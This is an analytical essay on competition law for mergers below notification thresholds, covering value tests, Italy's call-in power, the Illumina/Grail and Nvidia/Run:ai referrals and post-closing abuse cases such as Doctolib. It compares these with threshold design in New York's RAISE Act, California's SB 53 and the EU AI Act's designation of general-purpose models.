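So few filings are unlikely to include many killer acquisitions. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that these make up about 6 per cent of pharmaceutical acquisitions. If the same share applied to the first 18 German filings, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of finding none. With 100 filings, the chance would be only about 1 in 500, so the number of filings would no longer be a plausible explanation for finding none.

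The level of the threshold may matter more. "Killer Acquisitions" found that suspicious drug deals clustered just below an American threshold that was well under $100 million at the time, and €400 million is several times that. The dialysis clinic acquisitions that did so much harm in Wollmann's study cost a few million dollars each. A value test helps only when a small target sells for a high price, and many harmful deals are too cheap for it to catch.

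Defenders of the German and Austrian tests can reply that the tests may deter harmful deals, which would then never appear in the statistics. This is plausible but hard to check. A stronger reply is that in JenaValve and Grail the price was high enough, and only the local-activity condition prevented a review. That is a reason to rewrite the condition, as the German bill does, rather than abandon value tests.

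The most recent official assessment of the German test, also in the bill, is that the test has basically proved itself. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The bill names deals that escaped the test but no harmful deal that the test stopped. According to the bill, no start-up is known to have lost a planned sale because of the test. This is reassuring, but some lost sales may be unknown because buyers seldom announce that they have decided against making an offer.

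The case for keeping the test rests partly on its low cost. For a simple case, the German federal government assumes 60 hours of staff time at €62.40 an hour and €15,000 in legal fees. Thirty such filings a year would cost about €560,000, excluding the authority's own fees. The short notice would cut the cost per deal by about two-thirds. These costs are trivial for companies paying more than €400 million, so the test would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one moderately harmful merger in a decade.

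### New York's spending test

An AI law with a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory with few sales, much as a turnover test misses an acquisition like WhatsApp's. A legislature could instead base the threshold on the developer's training spending, the money it has raised, or its valuation.

New York first used a spending test. Under the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) explains that a model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost more than $5 million.

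Cooley describes the $5 million as a minimum for any single frontier model. That reading changes little, because a model that wasn't distilled had to cost more than $100 million to qualify anyway.

The test covered distillation by large developers but not by small companies. If a laboratory had spent $300 million on frontier models and then $6 million on distilling one of them into a smaller model, the smaller model would also have been a frontier model, and the laboratory would have needed a safety protocol for it before release. A company whose only spending was $6 million on distilling somebody else's model would have been far below the $100 million total and would have had no duties.

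The amendment of March 2026 removed both spending tests and the rule on distillation, and adopted California's revenue test. Cooley reports that Hochul had signed the original act on condition that the legislature amend it, and had raised concerns in a memo. The main reason given for the amendment was consistency with California. Consistency lets a developer prepare largely the same documents for both states, but it doesn't explain why revenue is the better measure.

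The change affects companies in opposite directions:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Has spent $400 million on training and earns $80 million a year | Large developer | Lighter duties only |
| Has spent $90 million on training and earns $5 billion a year | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| Has spent $400 million on training, earns $2 billion a year, and releases a distilled model that cost $6 million | Distilled model covered | Distilled model probably not covered |

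(The first two rows assume that the developer has no affiliates.)

The case in the second row supports the amendment, because falling prices would have made it more common. Performing 10^26 operations on chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation, takes about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour, but $69 million at $1 an hour, and at the lower price the model would no longer have counted. The original act would gradually have exempted models as powerful as those it first covered. New York could have avoided this by dropping the cost condition for single models and keeping the $100 million total and the rule on distillation.

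### Which figure is easiest to understate

There is no documented case of a developer lowering any of these figures to avoid an AI law. The table shows where each would be vulnerable:

| Measure | Who else knows it | How a developer could lower it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Auditors, tax authorities, customers | Let a partner sell the model and record only its own share | Count what the final customers pay |
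| Training cost | The cloud company | Get cheap computing from an investor | Use market prices |
| Funds raised | Investors and their lawyers | Take loans or free computing instead of selling shares | Count those too |
| Valuation | Investors in the latest round | Raise money on terms that set the share price later | Let the regulator estimate it |

Training cost is probably the easiest to understate. In the example above, a 30 per cent discount from a friendly cloud company would reduce the cost from $139 million to $97 million. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have valued computing at average market prices, whatever the developer had paid. But the developer would still have had to assess those prices and count the operations, so the difficulties of counting training compute would have remained.

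The main risk with revenue is a legitimate accounting choice. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a model and the cloud company keeps a quarter, the developer may record $600 million or $450 million, depending on which company the accounting rules treat as the seller. Understating revenue outright is harder because customers and tax authorities have their own records.

Companies usually have a strong reason not to understate their valuation, because a high one helps them raise money and recruit staff. But a private company's valuation may be a year old, and it can halve when the market falls even though the company's models are as capable as before. A developer that doesn't need new investors may have no recent valuation.

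The money a developer has raised is a better supplement to revenue. The total never falls, the developer knows it before training starts, and every investor has a record of its own contribution. A laboratory inside a large company may raise nothing from outsiders, but its parent's revenue already counts. A legislature could define a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue or has raised more than, say, $1 billion since its founding, including loans and free computing.

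## Powers to call in cases below the threshold

Turnover tests and value tests both depend on figures that a legislature sets in advance, and some harmful deals will fall below any such figure. A call-in power lets an authority review an individual deal below the threshold. The authority can then address cases that nobody foresaw, but firms can no longer be sure that a small deal will escape review. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over AI models.

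### How Italy calls in a deal

Companies must notify a merger in Italy if their combined Italian turnover is more than €595 million and at least two of them have more than €36 million each (2026 figures). A law of August 2022 also lets the Italian competition authority, AGCM, demand notification of some smaller deals. AGCM's *Comunicazione relativa all’applicazione dell’articolo 16, comma 1-bis, della legge 10 ottobre 1990* (2024), a notice amended in August 2026, explains the conditions. The deal must be of a certain size, it must pose a risk to competition, and no more than six months may have passed since it closed.

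A deal satisfies the size condition if it meets one of the two turnover figures or if the companies have more than €5 billion of turnover worldwide. If a chain with €2 billion of Italian turnover buys a local competitor with €10 million, the deal meets only the €595 million figure, so AGCM can call it in. AGCM can also call in a merger between two firms with €40 million each. But it cannot call in a merger between two firms with €20 million each, even if they are the only suppliers in their region.

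AGCM must also see "concrete risks to competition", in the words of the English version of its *Notice on the Enforcement of Article 16(1-bis) of Law 287* (2024). To make this test more predictable, AGCM lists cases in which it is unlikely to act. One is a merger of competitors that would together have less than 25 per cent of the market. Others depend on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares.

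Suppose five firms have 30, 28, 20, 20 and 2 per cent of a market. The index is 900 + 784 + 400 + 400 + 4, or 2,488. If the largest firm buys the smallest, the index rises by 120 to 2,608. AGCM is unlikely to act when a deal leaves the index above 2,000 but raises it by less than 150, so it would not normally act on this one.

But the firm with 2 per cent could be a start-up about to win many of the leader's customers. AGCM therefore also considers whether the target is an important innovator, and whether the price is very high compared with the target's turnover. If neither company has any sales in Italy, the authority can look at Italian users, research sites or plans to enter the market. Even an application for approval to sell a drug there can count, whereas Austria's courts required existing activity in the JenaValve case.

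Once AGCM demands notification, the companies have 30 days to file. The Global Legal Post's *Italy* (2026) explains that Italian law lets companies complete a merger before clearance, although AGCM can order them to suspend the merger when it opens an in-depth review. AGCM has 30 days to decide whether to open one. The in-depth review takes up to 90 days, or 120 if the companies fail to supply information.

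The standard of proof rises during this process. AGCM can call in a deal if it has a reasoned view that the deal appears at first sight to meet the conditions. To prohibit the deal, AGCM has to show that it would significantly impede effective competition, as with any other merger.

Because these periods run one after another, a buyer could learn almost a year after closing that it has to undo the purchase. If a deal closes on 1 March 2027, AGCM can demand notification until about 1 September. The companies then have until early October to file, and the first review ends around the end of that month. An in-depth review could last until late January 2028, or late February with the extension.

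Companies can shorten the uncertainty by telling AGCM about the deal before closing or up to two months after. The authority then has 30 days to say whether it will demand a full notification. MLex's *Italy tightens deadline for merger call-in decisions* (2026) reports that it had 60 days until August 2026. If AGCM replies that it won't demand one, the notice doesn't bind it to that answer, but it would probably need a good reason to change its mind.

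### Article 22 and Illumina

National call-in powers matter for the whole EU because of Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. Article 22 lets member states ask the European Commission to review a deal below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the state that asks. The provision dates from 1989, when some member states, including the Netherlands, had no national merger control. For years the Commission discouraged states from referring deals they couldn't review under their own laws.

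In March 2021 the Commission reversed this policy. It wanted to review purchases of promising drug and technology companies with little turnover, so it published guidance encouraging states to refer deals even if they fell below the states' own thresholds. Companies could then comply with every notification rule in Europe and still face a Commission review. Weil notes that under the guidance the Commission generally considered a referral inappropriate more than six months after a publicly known closing, and the Commission relied on similar reasoning when it refused the Vanderlande case in 2026.

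Illumina's purchase of Grail was the test case. France asked the Commission to review it in March 2021, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission feared that Illumina would hold back Grail's competitors, which needed Illumina's sequencing machines to develop cancer tests. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, before the review ended. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it early.

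On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the case. Under the ruling, the Commission can't accept a referral from a national authority that has no jurisdiction to review the deal, according to *How Illumina/Grail Is Affecting EU Merger Control 1 Year On* (Geisel and Bourgeois, 2025).

The Commission had relied on the wording of Article 22, which refers to "any concentration" below the EU thresholds. The court found the wording inconclusive, so it looked at the provision's history and purpose. The legislature had wanted to help states without merger control, and later also to spare companies several national reviews of the same deal. The court saw no sign that the legislature had meant Article 22 to cover any deal the turnover thresholds missed. The Regulation has a separate procedure for changing those thresholds, and member states can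 change their own.

The court also relied on legal certainty in ruling against the Commission. It held that companies should be able to tell easily whether an authority will review their deal, which one, and how long the review will take. Under the 2021 policy, they would have had to approach authorities across Europe to find out.

After the ruling, the Commission withdrew its decisions against Illumina, including the fine. The withdrawal came too late to save the deal. Illumina had also been fighting the FTC over it and had spun off Grail in June 2024.

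EU member states with no merger control can still refer deals to the Commission. The General Court confirmed this in July 2025 in a case about Brasserie Nationale, a Luxembourg brewery. Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025) describes the judgment as upholding the Commission's broad discretion to accept referrals. But Luxembourg is the only member state left without merger control, and it plans to introduce a regime that includes a call-in power.

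### Nvidia and Run:ai

It remained unclear whether a call-in power gives a national authority the jurisdiction that the Court of Justice requires, but the Commission assumed that it does. According to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, the Commission quickly began to encourage authorities with call-in powers to refer cases, and Italy soon referred one.

In April 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. Run:ai's revenues were negligible, so the deal met neither the EU's nor Italy's notification threshold. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, called it in and asked the Commission to take over the review. The Commission accepted on 31 October 2024 and cleared the deal on 20 December. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, it found no competition concerns, partly because Run:ai's customers had good alternatives.

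Nvidia nevertheless asked the General Court to annul the decision to accept the case. The judgment can't affect the clearance, but it could affect Nvidia's later purchases. Nvidia objects to a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", according to the case summary in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025). It argues that such referrals breach the principles of legal certainty, proportionality and equal treatment, and upset the division of powers among the EU's institutions. It also argues that courts should read Article 22 narrowly because it is an exception.

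AGCM does have discretion over which deals to call in, and it can act after closing, although Nvidia had not yet completed this purchase. The objection that the power is loosely defined is more debatable. AGCM had published its notice two months before Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, and a company of Nvidia's size that is buying an AI start-up can see that AGCM might call in the deal. But the figures on market share don't help much when the target has hardly any revenue, and the buyer then has to guess what AGCM thinks of the start-up's future.

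Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late. Article 22 gives a state 15 working days, counted from the notification if the deal requires one and otherwise from the day the state learns of the deal. Debevoise advises companies that a press release or informal contacts won't give them certainty about timing. With a call-in, the companies notify only because the authority tells them to. If the 15 days start with that notification, the authority largely controls when its own deadline begins.

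The court held a two-day hearing in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers, MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* reports. The judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts, according to Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (2026). The lack of a challenge could matter because it is harder to argue that Italy had no jurisdiction if the call-in was valid under Italian law. The court had not ruled by June 2026.

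National authorities support the Commission. Martijn Snoep, who chairs the Dutch competition authority, told members of the European Parliament that the Merger Regulation already allows a referral after a call-in (Snoep (2026), in *Contribution of Martijn Snoep to the European Parliament’s working group*). Geoffrey Gray of the Irish authority told a conference in June that if states can't refer the deals they call in, several authorities may review the same deal at different times (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*).

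Gray is probably right that one review in Brussels would be easier for companies than five national ones. But this answers only part of Nvidia's objection, since a company still can't predict whether anyone will call in its deal. Gray also calls the powers "pro-business", because Ireland and other countries introduced them together with higher thresholds. The Commission has been cautious. According to Weil, as of June 2026 it had not accepted another below-threshold referral based on a call-in power since Run:ai.

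### How authorities have used the power

In June 2026 the European Competition Network (2026), which brings together the national authorities and the Commission, counted nine EU states with call-in powers. They are Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden, which has had its power since 1997. Another twelve were considering such a power, so 21 of the 27 member states could eventually have one. Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU but follow many of its rules, also have call-in powers.

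Authorities rarely use these powers. Gray said that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine states had called in only one merger. That count seems slightly low, since the network lists two Lithuanian cases and Weil reports two Danish ones on successive days in August 2025. But even two or three deals per country would be far fewer than authorities review under their ordinary thresholds.

The cases that the network and Weil describe come mostly from ordinary industries:

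| Country and year | Business | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, 2021 | Online ticket sales | Prohibited |
| Lithuania, 2022 | Maintenance of lifting equipment | Cleared with conditions |
| Iceland, 2021 | Medical imaging | Prohibited |
| Iceland, 2024 | Fibre network | Companies gave up the deal |
| Italy, 2024 | Cement and concrete | Cleared with conditions |
| Italy, 2024 | AI software (Nvidia and Run:ai) | Referred to the Commission and cleared |
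| Denmark, 2025 | Taxis (Uber and Dantaxi) | In-depth review |
| Denmark, 2025 | Medical equipment (OneMed and Kirstine Hardam) | Under review |

Legislatures often justify call-in powers by pointing to large companies that buy innovative start-ups, but authorities have mostly intervened in small or local markets, where two modest companies can be each other's main competitors. Like the American dialysis clinics, these companies often sell for too little to meet a value test, so a call-in power can cover mergers that the test would miss.

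The network cites five of these cases as proof that the powers are useful. All five ended in a prohibition, conditions or an abandoned deal, so the authorities did find real problems. But the network chose the examples itself, and they don't show how often call-ins prove unnecessary or how many harmless deals companies dropped because they feared a call-in.

Germany has tried a different approach, singling out a company in advance. In November 2025 its competition authority ordered Remondis, a waste company, to notify all its future mergers in waste management, even those below the German thresholds. Weil reports that this was the first such order. Remondis knows which deals it must notify, but it has to notify many harmless ones. The authority also has to identify the company beforehand, so the method works better for a large firm that buys many small ones than for a single unexpected purchase.

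### The safeguards that the authorities proposed

In its statement of 23 June 2026, the network was partly responding to the complaint about legal certainty. It recommends that authorities call in only deals that no other national threshold covers and that could, at first sight, have material anticompetitive effects in their country. Legislatures could add conditions, such as a link to the country or a minimum turnover, deal value or market share. The power should in principle expire after a set period.

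The network also recommends that states consider giving companies ways to find out whether a deal might be called in, such as informal guidance, consultations or voluntary notification. Italy already meets all of these recommendations.

None of this is binding, and the network suggests no common time limit or market share. A company that sells in every member state could therefore face up to 21 sets of conditions and deadlines. Snoep had told the Parliament in March that national rules should be as similar as possible to avoid fragmentation, but the statement leaves most of the details to each legislature.

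In *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*, the law firm CMS expects significant legal uncertainty for investors in concentrated or innovative markets. It warns that checking whether a deal meets the thresholds is no longer enough, and that investors must also judge whether an authority might think the deal harmful. A large company's lawyers already make that judgement for bigger deals. The extra work is more of a burden when both companies are small, and a fast reply to a voluntary notice helps most in those cases.

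### Designating an AI model

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that figure, Articles 51 and 52 let the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

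Under the criteria in Annex XIII, the Commission considers the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and the computation, cost, time or energy that went into training. It also considers what kinds of input and output the model handles, how well it does on tests, how autonomously it can act, which tools it can use and how many users it has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Act doesn't state how much weight each criterion has.

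The Commission can start the process itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the class, and it must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then designate the model but doesn't have to.

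This power is the Act's main way to cover capable models that need little training compute. If a small distilled model performed as well as the best models on a wide range of tests, the Commission could designate it based on those results.

The power would probably still not cover two kinds of dangerous model. It applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that can only design proteins is unlikely to qualify, however harmful its designs. Because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, the standard also rises every year. A small model that could help with serious cyberattacks might be a year behind the best models and so fall short on capabilities. The power would then cover it only if the Commission could show an equivalent impact.

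The Commission must give reasons for a designation and normally let the provider respond first. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU courts. In the Facebook Marketplace case, the General Court annulled a designation that relied on past data, so the Commission would be wise to test the current version of a model before it decides.

There appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public. The lack of a designation isn't very surprising, because the Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules only since August 2026 and the best models are trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP.

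### Arguing for an exemption

Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider that wants an exemption has the burden of proof. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider doesn't sufficiently substantiate.

The threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to produce the evidence. Suppose two developers release models with identical, fairly ordinary test results, but one used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 9.5 × 10^24. The first developer has the full duties unless it persuades the Commission that its model is harmless, while the second has none of them unless the Commission makes a case against its model.

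An exemption should get easier to argue for as the best models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most capable in the world in early 2023. A similar model released today would probably be far behind the best ones, and its developer could show this with public tests. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, and a developer that waits a year for an exemption still has to pay for a year of compliance.

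A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It has to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model in February 2027, the provider could ask in August and argue, for instance, that newer models were far more capable. If the Commission refused, the provider could try again six months later. The Act's text offers this procedure only for designated models, although providers of models that fall into the class because of their compute may have equally good reasons to ask.

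### California's decision to leave the power out

California has no comparable power. The legislature struck from SB 53 a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but even that would have changed them for every developer rather than designating a single model.

Suppose a small laboratory releases a model in February 2027 that used 8 × 10^24 operations and is as capable as the best models. The European Commission could start work on a designation immediately, but California would have to amend its law. A bill passed in September 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force at once. By then, most of the laboratory's competitors would probably have released better models.

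In return, developers in California get certainty. A laboratory clearly below 10^26 operations knows that the state can't impose a frontier developer's duties on it next month. It also doesn't have to worry that a hostile official will single it out, which is an advantage if AI policy becomes partisan. This certainty would be worth more if the duties were heavier. At present a designated developer would mostly have to publish documents and report incidents, so the legislature gave up a useful power to protect developers from a fairly small burden.

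### Which safeguards the AI Act lacks

The AI Act has a legal test, a duty to give reasons and a right to reassessment. It lacks most of what makes Italy's call-in power predictable:

| Safeguard | Italian call-in power | AI Act designation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | One turnover figure, or €5 billion worldwide | None, but the model must be general-purpose |
| Legal test | Concrete risks to competition | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
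| Guidance on when the authority is unlikely to act | Market shares and HHI figures | No figures |
| Last date for using the power | Six months after closing | None |
| Advance enquiry | Voluntary notice, with a reply in 30 days | No set procedure or deadline |
| Deadline for the final decision | 30 days, plus up to 120 for an in-depth review | None |

Nvidia's complaint about loosely defined, discretionary powers would therefore apply to the AI Act at least as well as to Italian merger law. But a court would probably be less receptive to it, because the legislature wrote the power to designate models into the AI Act itself, whereas in Illumina the Commission had extended its own power through guidance. Designation also has milder consequences for the developer, who can normally keep the model on the market by taking on the extra duties, than prohibition has for merging firms, which must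 undo the merger at great expense.

The Commission could supply some of the missing safeguards without changing the law. It could say, for example, that it is unlikely to designate a model that used less than 10^24 FLOP and scores well below the best models on a named set of tests. It should keep the word "unlikely", as AGCM does, because a definite promise could create a loophole, as the FTC staff's advice on special dividends did. The Commission could also offer to answer developers' enquiries within 30 days, provided they report any large improvement in the model afterwards.

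Copying the six-month limit into AI law would be a mistake. A merger happens once, and the authority can judge most of its likely effects soon after closing, but a model can become more dangerous long after release, when its developer trains it further or users connect it to new tools. A limit would also encourage developers to hold back a model's more worrying features until the period had passed.

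The Commission still has good reason to act quickly, especially when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights. A designation after release can oblige the developer to assess the risks and report incidents, but it can't secure copies that thousands of people already have. Early enquiries are therefore most useful for these models, and the Commission could invite developers to make one before they publish the weights.

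## Finding and reviewing cases after the fact

An authority can call in a deal or designate a model only if it knows the deal or model exists. It may not find out until months or years later, when it may be able to do little about it.

### How an authority hears of an unreported deal

Authorities' main sources of cases include competitors. Both of the best-known French cases began with a competitor's complaint, and a rival's lobbying prompted the attempt to refer Vanderlande's purchase of Siemens Logistics to the European Commission. Authorities also read the business press. The Belgian authority opened its investigation of a flour merger shortly after the companies announced the deal.

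Complaints are a biased source of cases, though. A competitor suffers if the merged firm can shut it out of the market, but gains if the merger only raises prices, because it can then raise its own. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that competitors' profits rose after unreported mergers. The companies best placed to notice a harmful merger may therefore have no reason to report it. Customers have a reason, but some, such as dialysis patients, are unlikely to know that merger control exists.

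The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with this by requiring a gatekeeper to tell the European Commission about any merger it plans with another digital company, however small (Article 14). The gatekeeper must give the value of the deal, the companies' turnover and the reasons for the purchase. The Commission passes this information on to the national authorities, and it can fine a gatekeeper up to 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to report a deal. Reporting places little burden on the gatekeeper because it doesn't start a waiting period.

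Article 14 covers only a few companies. Nvidia wasn't a gatekeeper when it bought Run:ai, so it didn't have to report the deal. The reports have also become less useful since the Illumina ruling, which limited the deals that national authorities can refer to the Commission.

### The Remondis order

Germany's order against Remondis and its owner, the Rethmann Group, puts a similar duty on a single company. The order followed an inquiry into household waste, in which the Bundeskartellamt (2023) found that larger companies had made many acquisitions below the notification thresholds.

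According to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025*, the order applies only to the collection of non-hazardous household waste and the processing of waste glass, and only if the target earns at least €100,000 from those activities. Clifford Chance's *German FCO imposes merger notification obligation on Rethmann Group* (2025) adds that the target must also have more than €1 million in total German turnover. The ordinary threshold for a target is €17.5 million, so the order can cover the purchase of a local waste collector with €3 million in turnover. The order lasts three years, and the authority can extend it three times, for a maximum of twelve years.

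Once such an order is in force, the authority no longer has to search for the company's deals, but reaching that point is slow. The authority must first complete an inquiry into the whole sector and find objective signs that the company's future mergers could harm competition. Nearly two years passed between the end of the waste inquiry and the order, and Rethmann has said it will challenge the order in court. Rosenfeld and Steinbarth report that the Bundeskartellamt itself has called the power cumbersome in practice.

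### Treating a completed merger as an abuse

Where an authority has no call-in power, or has missed its deadline, it may still be able to use the general competition rules. In October 2016 TDF, a French television broadcasting company and former state monopoly, bought its competitor Itas in a deal below the French and EU thresholds. A year later another competitor, Towercast, complained that the purchase was an abuse of TDF's dominant position, which Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids.

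The French competition authority rejected the complaint in 2020. Under Article 21(1) of the EU Merger Regulation, the Regulation "alone" applies to mergers, and the authority took this to mean that Article 102 did not. Towercast appealed, and a Paris court asked the EU's highest court for its interpretation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), in its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 16 March 2023*, disagreed with the French authority. Article 102 is a treaty rule, and the Merger Regulation, as ordinary legislation, can't stop it from applying. Article 21(1) only governs how the Regulation relates to other legislation. The court also cited the Regulation's preamble, which describes the treaty's competition rules as applicable to some mergers but insufficient to control all of them.

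The court set a demanding test. An authority has to show that a dominant firm's purchase substantially impeded competition, to the point where the only companies left in the market are ones whose behaviour depends on that firm. Showing that the purchase made the firm stronger isn't enough on its own.

TDF asked the court to apply this interpretation only to future deals, since many companies had completed small mergers in good faith. The court refused, holding that the ruling followed from settled case law and that nobody had shown how many deals it would put at risk.

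The ruling didn't decide whether TDF had broken the law. LexBlog reports that in June 2024 the Paris court annulled the rejection of the complaint and sent the case back for more investigation, partly because so much time had passed. In December 2024, eight years after the purchase, the case was still undecided.

### Doctolib

France's authority has since used the Towercast ruling to fine Doctolib, which runs an online service for booking medical appointments. Doctolib bought its main competitor, MonDocteur, in July 2018 in a deal below the thresholds. The medical software company Cegedim Santé complained, and officials searched Doctolib's offices in 2021.

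According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité fines Doctolib €4,665,000 for abusing its dominant position*, investigators found unusually frank documents in which Doctolib called MonDocteur "competitor #1" and said it wanted to "kill the product". Doctolib expected the purchase to let it raise prices by 10 to 20 per cent. After the purchase, it raised its prices several times, by 3 percentage points more than it had planned, and lost no customers, although competing services were cheaper.

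An authority that reviews a merger in advance has to predict such effects. The French authority could observe them, which is the best argument for reviewing mergers after the fact. But it seems to have read the Court of Justice's test rather loosely. Elkins, Green and Duval report that Doctolib denied that its competitors had become dependent on it. The authority answered that none of them had been able to challenge Doctolib since, but a company can be too weak to challenge a market leader without depending on it.

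Only €50,000 of the €4,665,000 fine was for the merger. The rest was for contracts that had tied doctors to Doctolib's services. The authority said it kept the merger fine low because the law was uncertain before the Towercast ruling, although the Court of Justice had told TDF that the law was already clear enough. A company that buys a competitor today can't cite that uncertainty, so €50,000 is a poor guide to future fines. The authority also ordered Doctolib to publish a summary of the decision, but it announced no order to undo the merger. Doctolib has appealed (Comte, 2026, *Doctolib appeals French antitrust fine for abusing market dominance*).

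### Flour, broadband and a drug for dogs

Belgium's authority has moved much faster. In January 2025 it began investigating Dossche Mills, which planned to buy the part of its competitor Ceres that sold flour to artisanal bakeries. The two were the largest Belgian producers of this flour, but the deal was below the national thresholds.

Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* (2025) notes that Dossche's market share was only 25 to 35 per cent, too low for a dominant position, so Article 102 didn't apply. The Belgian Competition Authority instead used Article 101, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, and treated the sale contract as such an agreement. Its *Wheat flour case (Towercast 101)* (2025) also describes the deal as part of a strategy of serial acquisitions. The companies abandoned the deal in March, after the authority sent them its preliminary conclusions.

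No court has tested this use of Article 101, and its limits are unclear. Every purchase of a company involves a contract, so Article 101 could in principle reach any merger that harms competition, whatever the size of the firms. The case also had an unusual history. According to White & Case's *Think you are below the radar?*, the same authority had found illegal agreements between Dossche and Ceres in 2013, and its concerns led Dossche to drop an earlier attempt to buy Ceres in 2019.

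In the flour case, the authority acted before the sale closed, so it had no merger to undo. In an earlier case, the telecoms company Proximus had already bought the assets of EDPnet, a small broadband provider, when the authority opened an investigation within a week of the Towercast ruling. In June 2023 the authority ordered Proximus to keep EDPnet viable and separate during the investigation. Proximus sold EDPnet to another company, Citymesh, that November, according to Chambers. The order was probably decisive, because it left a working company to sell.

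The European Commission has opened one case of its own. Zoetis, an American animal health company, was developing Librela, an antibody for arthritis pain in dogs, when it acquired ranevetmab, a competing drug that was also in late development. Zoetis then stopped work on ranevetmab. Goodwin's *European Commission’s First-Ever Abuse of Dominance Probe* (2024) explains that the Commission suspects this kept the drug from reaching the market through another company. The case therefore concerns both the purchase and what Zoetis did with the drug. Weil reports that the Commission opened the case in March 2024 and had announced nothing further by June 2026.

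These are the main cases so far:

| Deal | Country or authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TDF and Itas | France | Undecided in December 2024 |
| Asset swaps between meat-cutting companies | France | Dismissed for lack of evidence |
| Doctolib and MonDocteur | France | €50,000 fine, under appeal |
| Proximus and EDPnet | Belgium | Proximus sold the business |
| Dossche Mills and Ceres | Belgium | Companies gave up the deal |
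| Retriever and Infomedia | Sweden | Closed without action |
| Brink's and Ziemann | Netherlands | No outcome reported by June 2026 |
| Zoetis and ranevetmab | European Commission | No outcome reported by June 2026 |

Only the two Belgian investigations preserved a competitor, and in both the authority stepped in before the businesses had combined.

### American challenges to completed deals

The American agencies can sue over deals of any size under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition and sets no deadline for government lawsuits. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over shares in General Motors that it had bought about forty years earlier.

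The case against Bazaarvoice, which sells software for customer reviews, shows how after-the-fact review can work for an unreported deal. In June 2012 Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, for about $168 million, and the HSR Act didn't require it to report the purchase. The Department of Justice sued seven months later and won in January 2014, relying largely on internal documents about eliminating a rival. Bazaarvoice then had to sell PowerReviews, for about $30 million.

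The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta had the opposite result. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It reported both deals, and the FTC let them go ahead. In December 2020 the FTC sued to make Meta sell the two businesses. It relied on the law against monopolies rather than section 7, so it had to prove that Meta held a monopoly.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever its position had been in 2012 or 2014, and by 2025 Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

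A challenge in 2012 would have been difficult for a different reason. Instagram had 13 employees and almost no revenue, so the FTC would have had to persuade a court that Instagram might become a serious competitor to Facebook. Waiting gave the FTC much better evidence of what Instagram could become, but the market changed in the meantime. The case against Bazaarvoice was easier because PowerReviews was already an established rival and the Department sued within months.

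### Deterrence and certainty

The main argument for late review is that it reaches deals that were restructured to avoid filing and deals that nobody thought to cover. A buyer that knows this has less reason to work around a threshold, though how much less depends on what it stands to lose. Bazaarvoice lost about $138 million on the resale, roughly four-fifths of what it had paid. Other software companies will have noticed that loss, but a €50,000 fine is too small to deter them in the same way.

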